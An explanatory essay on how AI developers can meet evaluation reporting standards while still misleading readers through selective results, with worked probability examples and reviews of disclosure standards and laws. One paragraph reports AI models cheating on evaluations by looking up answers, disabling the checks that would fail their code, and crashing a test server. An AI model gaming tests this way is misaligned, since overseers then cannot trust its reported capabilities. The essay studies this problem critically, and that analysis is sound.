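# Can AI evaluation reporting standards be gamed?

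## Evaluations, reports and the difference between gaming each

Companies that build AI models test them before release and publish the scores. Customers use the scores to choose a product, and journalists use them to say who is ahead. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, observes that people also increasingly rely on them for assurance that a model is safe. The company that built the model usually also runs the tests, chooses which results to publish and writes the report. Several bodies have responded with reporting standards, which list what such a report must disclose. Disclosure may not be enough, because a developer could meet a standard in full and still give readers a wrong idea of its model by choosing selectively among its results. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with clinical trials, as did psychologists and economists with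 their experiments, and the remedies they tried offer some evidence about what might work for AI.

### From a test to a published table

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests, except that benchmarks can also steer the field they measure. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, and automatic tests check whether the model's code solves each one.

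Norwell, an invented company, has trained a model to write software and wants a score on a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. The model needs a harness, which is the software that supplies the prompt and tools such as a file editor, enforces a time limit, allows or refuses a retry, and scores the result. Many engineers call most of the harness the scaffold. A configuration is one full set of test choices: the harness, the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings that control how random the model's output is, the computing budget and the scoring method. A run is one execution of the benchmark on one model under one configuration.

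These choices can change scores a lot on some benchmarks and little on others. The research organisation Epoch AI found that popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond use different prompts and set the default randomness at 0, 0.5 or 1. When it varied both for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain on so short a test. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model works through a problem with tools, changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Engineers at Anthropic ran the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same model, harness and tasks, and found that success rates rose as the limits loosened. Under the strictest limits, a brief spike in memory use could kill a program that would otherwise have finished.

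Norwell tries two harnesses, three prompts and two time limits, so it has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 configurations. It runs each one once on the coding benchmark and seven others, which gives it 96 scores for its own model.

Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, is a legitimate part of testing. Without it, testers may badly underestimate what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, treats elicitation as experimentation. It advises testers to adjust their settings on different items from those used for the final score, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. A run log is a complete record of every run, including unpublished ones.

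A score means little alone, so Norwell needs a comparator, a rival or earlier model whose score goes beside the new one. It copies the rival's score from the rival's own launch announcement. Norwell's engineers have also run the rival's model in Norwell's harness, out of curiosity. The best scores they have seen on the coding benchmark are these:

| Harness | Norwell's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
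| Standard harness | 61% | 66% |
| Norwell's own harness | 68% | 71% |

The rival leads in both rows. Norwell then describes its tests in a model report (also called a model card or system card). It reports 68% for its own model and 66% for the rival's, so its model appears to be two points ahead. It names the harness behind each score and states where the rival's figure came from. The report's table includes six of the eight benchmarks.

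Some selection of this sort is normal in public announcements. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. They describe these benchmarks as a curated subset, unlikely to match what the developers ran internally.

### Gaming the test and gaming the report

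Gaming an evaluation means raising the score without raising the ability the test is supposed to measure, which makes the score itself misleading. The crudest way is to train the model on the test items, so it can recall answers it could not have worked out. Baack and colleagues also mention a milder form, in which developers optimise for what they know of the testing method.

A developer games a report by choosing among scores from real runs so that true statements leave the reader with a false belief. Norwell's 68% and the rival's 66% are each a good measurement of something, but showing them side by side without the 71% misleads the reader.

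Gaming an evaluation and gaming a report are detected with different checks. Somebody who suspects Norwell of training on the test can write new tasks of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls. Somebody who suspects the report can rerun the printed configuration, but will get about 68% again and learn nothing about the runs Norwell left out. Real scores tend to survive this kind of rerun. Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs, using one model per company, and found that they agreed within the margin of error. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, and Epoch measured 84.8%. This suggests that individual scores are honest, at least on this benchmark, but it is almost no evidence about whether developers report results selectively.

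Schauer and Zeckhauser, a legal scholar and a policy analyst, call the wider practice paltering. In *Paltering* (2009), they describe a lie as having three elements: an intent to deceive, a literally false statement, and a listener who ends up with a false belief. Paltering involves the same intent and effect without the false statement. Their example is a bridge player who mentions reaching the finals of a world championship, but not that a sizable share of pairs get that far or that he has more often done worse. They suspect that palters do more harm in total than lies because they are harder to identify, so people get away with them.

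The rule in the Federal Register (2024), which covers health research with US federal funding, defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. It excludes honest error from misconduct. Falsification is harder to separate from selective reporting, because the rule's definition includes "omitting data or results" so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. On a plain reading, Norwell's missing 71% might qualify. But a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, and if nearly every developer selects its results, a developer that does so has hardly departed from accepted practice. The rule does not govern a company's privately funded tests, but it shows that the line between selection and falsification depends partly on what a field tolerates.

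One case near that line is Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", in an interview that The Decoder summarised. He said the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats this as admitted manipulation. How to classify it depends on how the scores were labelled. If a table lists scores from several models under one model's name, some of its statements are false, which is worse than gaming a report. If the table names the variant behind each score, every statement is true, but readers may still assume that a single model can achieve all the scores.

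Sometimes the model itself does the cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's test records for such cases. They define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. Some models looked up answers on the internet, and others switched off the checks that would have failed their code. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, models that were supposed to exploit a particular flaw crashed the server instead, and at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success achieved by cheating. On two public benchmarks the rates were a few tenths of a percent or less. If a developer publishes a score without knowing that it includes such successes, that is an honest error, but it would be harder to call it one if the developer's staff had read the logs.

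### Three conditions for a gamed report

A report is gamed, in the sense that matters for reporting standards, when three things hold:

1. Every statement in it is true.
2. Every field that the standard requires is filled.
3. A reader who saw everything the developer saw would reach a different conclusion.

The requirement of truth excludes fabrication and also honest mistakes, such as a mistyped score. Requiring every field to be filled excludes reports that merely lack detail, which are common. In September 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within a week, and the published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at coding with tools, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complained that developers often publish such results with very little information on harness, prompts or tools. A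 standard can require that information, but Norwell supplied it, so its case is harder to address.

Comparing a report with what the developer saw distinguishes gaming from ignorance without anyone having to guess the developer's motives. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it reported GPT-4 scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released stronger versions. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, points out that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Yet Chan thinks the choice was not unreasonable, since Anthropic used OpenAI's published figures and added a footnote about higher ones. If Anthropic's staff did not realise that those higher figures came from a newer model, a reader with the same information would have drawn the same conclusion, and the report was out of date but not gamed.

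The list omits intent, which Schauer and Zeckhauser include. A team that reports the results of its best configuration may sincerely believe that this is the fairest test of its model, but the reader is just as misled. The conditions therefore describe the report and leave open whether anyone behaved badly. The drawback is that only someone with the run log can apply the comparison properly, and outsiders seldom have it.

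### Two borderline cases

Suppose Norwell drops a 200-question science benchmark because it turns out to be broken. Developers have good reasons to do this. OpenAI, for example, released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). If the faults make the scores meaningless, a reader who saw everything would ignore the scores too, so the report is not gamed.

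But many faults affect only part of a benchmark. Suppose 30 of the 200 questions have wrong answer keys, so no model gets credit for them, and Norwell's model scores 116 (58%) to the rival's 132 (66%). On the 170 sound questions, the scores are 68% and 78%, so Norwell is further behind. A reader with all the evidence would want these corrected scores, and dropping the benchmark hides a real weakness even though the stated reason is true. The reader would also want to know whether Norwell looked for wrong answer keys in the benchmarks where it was winning.

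The other case is a developer that reports only its best agent setup, meaning the model together with its tools and harness, because that is the product it sells. Epoch AI considers a standardized harness usually enough for comparing models, but says that measuring the frontier of ability requires testing the leading products. If Norwell writes that its product solves 68% of the tasks, and customers get the same harness and time limit, the lower scores from discarded setups should not change anyone's mind, because the claim is about the product. But presenting the 68% next to the rival's 66% from a standard harness suggests that Norwell's model is better, which the engineers' own results contradict.

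OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024 is a real but mild example. Chan notes that OpenAI prompted the model to reason step by step on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and published its score of 88.7% beside scores that other models got without that prompting. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested like the others, which cuts its lead over Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption disclosed how OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had not been prompted that way.

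### An incentive in two directions

Developers have commercial reasons to want high scores on tests of useful ability, but it is less certain whether they act on this incentive at scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with their ability on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of optimising for scores or reporting them strategically. This is evidence against widespread gaming, but the comparison is poor at detecting selective reporting. It counted a benchmark as reported if any one of eight developers had ever published a score on it, so a company that hid a bad result on a benchmark its rivals reported would not stand out.

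Developers may instead want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because a high score can mean costly safeguards, a delayed release or unwelcome attention. The choices that raise a score can also lower it. For example, a developer can loosen the memory limit for a coding test, keep it tight for a hacking test, and disclose both limits truthfully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns about developers that publish results only for models with safeguards already in place. Such models look less dangerous than they might be once users find ways around the safeguards.

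Neglecting elicitation can lower a dangerous-capability score, just as deliberate gaming can. Elicitation takes time and money, and a developer has little reason to spend either on raising a score it would prefer to be low. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies often underestimate dangerous abilities because they withhold crucial tools from the model, let it give up too early or let it lose marks for formatting, all problems that real users could fix. It describes its examples as cherry-picked, because the public information does not allow a systematic analysis.

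Statistical choices are open to the same suspicion. OpenAI once tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, a task it divided into five stages. Chan reports that the combined improvement across the stages was statistically significant for participants with expertise. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five separate tests and applied the standard correction for multiple hypotheses, which lowers the usual 5% significance threshold to 1% for each test. It reported no significant effect. Such a correction would look rigorous if a company were claiming that its model improved coding, but here it favoured OpenAI by making a dangerous effect harder to establish. Outsiders can't tell from the report whether OpenAI chose it out of caution or convenience.

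Readers can't easily allow for any of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with the STREAM standard and found that many gave only basic information about elicitation. A reader may therefore know that a score is a lower bound on a model's ability but have no idea how far the true ability exceeds it.

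## What reporting standards ask developers to disclose

Readers who can't tell how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities need the developer to disclose more. Researchers have drafted several lists of what to disclose, and lawmakers have made some disclosure compulsory. Most items on the lists describe the run behind a published score, and very few would show that other runs took place.

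### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers at METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it with colleagues at GovAI and Stanford and consulted 23 outside experts before publishing it in August 2025. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a grader awards a report one point, half a point or nothing on each. The drafters think a report that falls short on any of the 28 does not give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

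The criteria on threat relevance require the developer to connect a test to a danger by naming the kind of attacker it has in mind, giving a sample question with an answer, and stating which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. In a hypothetical example given with the criteria, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would rule out expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. The developer must also state whether it set such thresholds before or after running the test.

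Nine criteria deal with how the test works. They cover the number of questions, how the developer chose them if it used only part of a benchmark, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed. The developer must also explain any departure from the method the benchmark's designer recommends. OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows why the method matters. o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1, on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models on a harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but somebody reading the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

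On elicitation, the developer states the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools, computing limits and sampling settings. On performance, it gives average or best scores, a margin of error, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions.

The baseline criteria require developers to compare the model with human experts and report how they recruited the experts and how much time the experts had. Developers who leave out this comparison must explain why and provide another point of reference. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added published expert scores to the same chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although on one test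 the experts took a harder version than the model did.

The remaining group covers interpretation. The developer gives its conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements among staff.

A reporting standard can be very useful in the o3 and Gemini examples. The missing information was a sentence or a few numbers, which a standard can explicitly require.

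### The few items that reach beyond the published runs

A grader applies STREAM to the evaluations in a single document, one at a time. A benchmark that the developer left out gets no grade, so leaving it out carries no penalty.

The item on the number of runs covers only those "included for the statistics reported", so developers can leave out the others. Norwell tried 12 configurations on its coding benchmark, once each, and published the best result. If a standard like STREAM covered coding, Norwell could truthfully report one run.

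The item on ablations is more useful. An ablation removes or changes part of a test's setup to find out how much that part matters. The developer must either report results under major, safety-relevant variations, such as different tools or weaker safeguards, or state that it did no such testing. The drafters hope this will discourage cherry-picking. A new harness can change a model's tools, so on a fair reading Norwell would have to publish the 61% that its model scored in the standard harness. It could still leave out its other prompts if it judged the differences minor, and changes to the sampling strategy usually don't count. No criterion covers runs on a competitor's model either, so Norwell wouldn't have to report the rival's 71%. The grader also sees only the document, so if a report lists two variations, the grader can't tell whether the developer tried two or ten.

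To address falsification, the developer must also describe what results would have significantly changed its conclusion about risk. For full marks, it must state whether it preregistered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. Preregistration makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the results. A company that has told a government institute that its alarm level is 60% can't easily claim, after a result of 63%, that the level was always 70%. But preregistration itself isn't required. The template that accompanies the standard lets the developer choose "was" or "was not", and a truthful "was not" meets the requirement. A preregistered interpretation also need not list the runs the developer plans, so it can reveal that a test was left out of the report only if it names that test.

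Another item can incidentally reveal unpublished tests. For full marks, the developer must mention any important evidence besides the graded benchmarks, and the drafters' own sample answer includes "unreported internal testing" of 12 threat scenarios. But the developer decides what was important and could easily omit a test that gave evidence against its conclusion.

By this count, three of the 28 criteria (ablations, falsification conditions and other evidence) could reveal an unreported result, but all three depend on the developer's own account. Some requirements apply only where relevant, and the drafters expect that poor compliance with these "will often be difficult for third parties to observe".

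### What a grade covers, and what a developer may withhold

STREAM grades only how developers report their tests, not the quality of the tests. A developer could run a weak test, with no tools and one attempt per question, describe it exactly, and earn full marks for its account of elicitation. STREAM accepts that a report can comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided that it gives outsiders what they need to find the flaws. It also warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

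There are reasonable arguments for requiring disclosure without grading quality. Experts don't agree on how to interpret tests of dangerous abilities, so a standard that graded quality would have to settle those disagreements itself. Critics also can't challenge weak elicitation until the developer has described it. But this approach relies on readers to find flaws in what the developer discloses, and when a developer reports selectively, the evidence is in the runs it left out.

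A full account of a biological test might include a working protocol or a method for getting round a model's safeguards. STREAM therefore lets developers withhold information that they believe could pose a meaningful security risk, as well as proprietary methods. The model report must then confirm that the developer gave the specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party must provide an attestation about it. STREAM flags the items that developers are expected to withhold in this way, but they may do the same with anything else that they reasonably believe the public should not see.

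Graders then treat the withheld item as disclosed. Readers have to rely on the institute instead of the evidence, and how much they should trust it depends on what it saw. If the institute examined a developer's secret methods for defeating safeguards and found them rigorous, its attestation is informative. But the attestation covers only the details the developer held back, and the standard doesn't require the institute to see a full run log.

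### What the other standards add

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on problems in evaluation reporting and designed a short summary card. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, and the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score. Unlike STREAM, it also includes a procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team and a timetable for replies. The researchers tried to fill in the card for three models from public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric or the prompting method behind any of the 13 scores they found. For OLMo 2, an open model, the developers had published only an average across six safety datasets, which can hide a bad result on any one of them.

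*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people doing the testing. Its template covers who the auditors were, how the developer chose and paid them, what access to the model they had, and who reviewed their work. These details are indirectly relevant to selective reporting, since an auditor whose next contract depends on the developer has a reason to be accommodating. Like STREAM, *Audit Cards* rates only thoroughness, so a report that includes a justification for having had no review gets the top score for that item.

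The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a separate project, presents a working tool that collects scores from public sources and flags what is missing from each. The tool is based on a framework drawn from 52 papers, which includes preregistration and pilot runs, but its fields cover only the items likely to appear in published documents. The researchers reasoned that requiring evaluators to fill in fields for which they publish no evidence would put people off, as earlier reporting tools had. Of preregistration and pilot runs, the tool keeps only a field for a link to a preregistration, which a developer might write using a protocol such as PREP-Eval.

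The international network of AI safety institutes has also issued guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It asks evaluators to disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits on interpreting the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also calls for a confidence interval on almost every score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, has an interval of roughly 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 right may be no better. The guidance advises evaluators to withhold three kinds of material: dangerous data, techniques for attacking a model, and test questions that later models might train on. These are mostly parts of a test's design, so the advice gives developers little excuse for withholding an ordinary score. The guidance also warns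 that overly rigid reporting formats could encourage gaming.

The table sorts what each of these asks for.

| Standard | Fields about the published run | Fields that could reveal an unpublished one |
|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Threat, questions, grading, model version, elicitation, scores, baselines, conclusions | Ablations; falsification conditions, if preregistered; other important evidence |
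| Dhar and colleagues, EvalCards | Languages, input types, benchmark, metric, prompting, safety results | None |
| Staufer and colleagues, Audit Cards | Auditors, scope, method, access, selection and pay, review | None |
| Reuel and colleagues, Evaluation Cards | Settings, benchmark documentation, who reported the score | A link to a preregistration |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Purpose, method, settings, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | None |

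The network's separate guidance on automated evaluation comes closer to addressing the problem because it includes an instruction for testers to record the settings they tried and discarded. This record would contain most of a run log, but testers could keep it without publishing it.

### What the law requires

According to the European Commission, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act, whose rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025 and become enforceable a year later.

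The Code goes further than STREAM by regulating the testing itself. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix that requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential attackers could do. A signatory that ran a weak test would breach the Code even if it reported the test candidly. Staufer and colleagues checked the Act and a late draft of the Code against the nine topics in their template and found that the two together required or recommended reporting on all nine. None of the other five national frameworks they examined, including China's and a since-repealed US executive order, covered more than two of the topics.

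The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), intended to create "more transparency", applies to developers of the most advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that considers transparency alone insufficient, summarises the main duties in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Large developers must publish their framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as biological attacks or loss of control over a model, and the results of the risk assessments they conduct. A company that conducts fewer assessments therefore has less to publish. Assessments of models for internal use are not published, but the state receives confidential summaries of them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

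According to the same analysis, the bill prohibits false *or misleading* statements. A gamed report misleads through true statements, so this clause could in principle cover a report that passes every checklist. But legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A team that sincerely thinks its best configuration is the fairest test would have a defence, and rebutting it would probably require evidence of the unpublished runs. Because the law is about catastrophic risk, it is also an unlikely remedy for Norwell's coding table.

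New York's RAISE Act borrows heavily from California's law, including the sentence stating the legislature's intent. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys such a model or a substantially modified version of one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The penalties are small relative to that revenue: Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later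 ones.

### How much developers disclose

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), three of STREAM's drafters graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades measure existing reporting habits, not compliance. The graders chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and invited the companies' safety teams to object to the grades.

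Sixteen of the 23 criteria that could be assessed were at least partly met for at least one test in the three reports, and eight were fully met. These totals combine the best results from all three reports, and individual tests did much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its best-documented test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No report even partly met the other seven criteria, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation and concrete falsification conditions. These seven also include one of the three items that could expose an unreported result.

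The graders suggest that companies that weigh evidence as a whole may find it hard to commit to falsification conditions. They recommend preregistering an indicative set that a company can revise later. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, so at least for OpenAI, the obstacle is publishing them.

Reports disclose even less about the testers. Staufer and colleagues used their template to score 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025, rating each part of the template from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 0.15 on how testers were selected and paid, and 0.35 on testers' access and resources.

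The STREAM graders had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, but the mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Both could be accurate, because the index covers much besides evaluation, including training data. The 2025 edition also changed some of its indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may come from those changes.

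The broadest and most recent figures come from Reuel and colleagues, whose tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, usually the output length limit or the randomness setting. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and developers 0.0%. The tool draws on leaderboards and standard testing software, so it may miss settings that a developer described only in a long report, and the true gap could be smaller.

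Outside scores are also scarce. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. The threshold ignores chance variation, and different setups could account for many of the gaps, so the contrast with Epoch AI's close agreement with developers on GPQA Diamond may be smaller than it looks. Readers usually can't check whether setups explain a gap, because so few settings are on record. Reuel and colleagues found that the field for a preregistration link was filled in 0.0% of the time.

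## Choosing which benchmarks to show

A developer can follow any of these standards and still choose which benchmarks appear in its report. If it chooses after seeing the scores, or with a good idea of what they will be, it is choosing selectively. Medical researchers do something similar when they report a different outcome from the one they registered. Readers would be wrong to treat the developer's table as a fair sample of what the model can do.

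### Eight wins out of twenty

Suppose that Norwell's model and its rival are equally good, and that Norwell tests both on 20 benchmarks. Each benchmark is an independent coin toss with no ties. Norwell wants to print a table of eight benchmarks with a win in every row, and it can do so whenever its model wins at least eight of the 20. Writing C(20, k) for the number of ways to pick k benchmarks from 20, the chance is

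1 − [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 7)] / 2²⁰ = 1 − 137,980 / 1,048,576 ≈ 87%.

If Norwell had named its eight benchmarks before running anything, its model would have had a (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, chance of winning all eight. The printed table would look the same whether Norwell chose the benchmarks before or after running them.

The rival can use the same trick. If Norwell's model wins between eight and 12 of the 20 benchmarks, which happens about 74% of the time, both models have at least eight wins. So each company could usually pick eight of the same 20 results and show its own model winning all of them.

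Even if Norwell's model were worse than its rival, with only a 40% chance of winning each benchmark, it would have a 58% chance of winning at least eight, but only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of winning eight named in advance. Selecting results helps less when a company runs fewer benchmarks. A company that ran eight and published six could show six wins over an equal rival only 14% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how many benchmarks the company ran, which a table of results doesn't include.

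Real benchmarks are not independent, because a model that does well on one mathematics test will probably do well on another. Suppose the 20 benchmarks fall into five groups of four, and one toss decides all four results in each group. In the most extreme case, one toss decides all 20 results.

| How the results are linked | Chance of at least 8 wins among 20 | Chance of winning 8 named in advance |
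|---|---|---|
| 20 separate tosses | 87% | 0.4% |
| Five groups, one toss each | 81% | 3%, if the eight cover every group |
| One toss for everything | 50% | 50% |

Choosing which benchmarks to show is less useful when their results are correlated, mostly because a model is then more likely to win on every benchmark shown without any cherry-picking. If the correlation is perfect, every benchmark gives the same result, so the choice makes no difference.

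Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in exactly the same order. Epoch warns that including models released years apart raises this figure, because they rank in the same order on almost any test. Launch tables usually compare rivals released within months of each other. These models have about the same general ability, so their results on each benchmark depend mostly on other factors, which leaves more room for cherry-picking than the correlation suggests.

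Some of that remainder is predictable. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* statistically analyzed many models' scores and found one dominant pattern, general capability, and a much weaker second one of borderline significance. The five models highest on the second pattern were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Models high on it tended to do well at computer-use tasks and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern may have changed since. If something like it persists, a developer can guess which benchmarks will favor its model before running any of them. The 1 in 256 figure is correct only if Norwell couldn't guess, so naming benchmarks in advance is weaker protection than that figure suggests.

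### A silly method and thirteen serious ones

The best demonstrations come from research on time series, sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or electricity use. Researchers test methods for classifying these sequences on the UCR archive, a public collection of datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a mock report on a new method called FQT. FQT beat a standard baseline on all 20 datasets in the report's table, cutting the error rate by between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points, and all of these numbers were true.

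First Quarter Truncation (FQT) is the baseline method with the first quarter of every sequence removed. It beat the baseline by at least one point on 19 of the archive's 85 datasets. On the other 66, it lost, drew or improved by less than a point. On one dataset of medical images, its error rate was 23 points higher. The researchers concede that readers would have recognized the flaw in this method once a paper explained it. But they think many algorithms do a little better on a few datasets and a lot worse on most, and that some of those algorithms sound plausible.

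The mock report shows how a bad method can look good if its inventors have many benchmarks to choose from. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) asked how many respectable methods could also benefit from such a choice. They ranked 13 forecasting methods, from classical statistics to deep learning, on subsets of 13 common datasets and looked for the subset on which each method ranked highest.

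With four datasets, which the paper describes as typical of published studies, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and 77% could make the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Using six datasets made it harder to put the wrong method first, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. TCN, one of the methods, ranked anywhere from first to 13th on individual datasets, and a favourable choice of six could still put it first.

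However, seven of the 13 methods could not come first on any choice of four datasets. The study measures how much researchers could mislead, but doesn't show that any of them did.

A short list of benchmarks is not necessarily misleading, and if chosen without looking at results, it can be more informative than a longer list chosen for its results. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tested rules that pick datasets by features such as size, without using any model's scores. For time-series classification, their best rule picked five datasets whose model rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the full set of 112. That figure is somewhat favourable because it comes from the best of several rules, and on recommender systems the rules did little better than choosing at random.

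### One launch, two tables

AI developers can choose from many benchmarks. In the 2025 launch announcements that Baack and colleagues collected, 63.2% of the 231 benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most frequently highlighted benchmark, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Much of this variation could be innocent, since companies build models for different purposes and new benchmarks appear constantly. The study also left out model cards, where developers may report more results. But this variation means that readers often can't compare two models on the same tests.

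OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lets readers compare a selected table of results with a fuller one, which is rare. A table near the top of the announcement lists nine benchmarks. Seven rows have scores for both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 scores higher on all seven. (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beats it on one of them.) Much longer tables at the foot of the page include 20 rows with scores for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scores higher on 12 and lower on eight.

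The 20 rows aren't independent, since several are versions of the same test, and the two companies' harnesses may differ. But 12 wins out of 20 is close to what the coin-toss model would produce for equal rivals, and readers first see a clean sweep. One of the eight losses was on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%. OpenAI had recommended that benchmark to other developers two months earlier, but its discussion of coding compares the 58.6% only with previous models.

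This choice doesn't game the report, because OpenAI printed the losses and anyone who reads to the end can correct the first impression. OpenAI's later launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also includes some losses. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Readers can't tell from either page whether OpenAI ran other benchmarks and left them out of the long tables too.

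### Benchmarks that outsiders can't run

The GPT-5.5 table at the top of the page includes a row labelled "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI describes this as a test of long coding tasks, which it estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. The row has no scores for other companies' models, and Ganhotra points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing in the announcement about what the benchmark contains or how the company vetted it. He found similar private tests in launches by Anthropic and by Cursor, which makes coding software.

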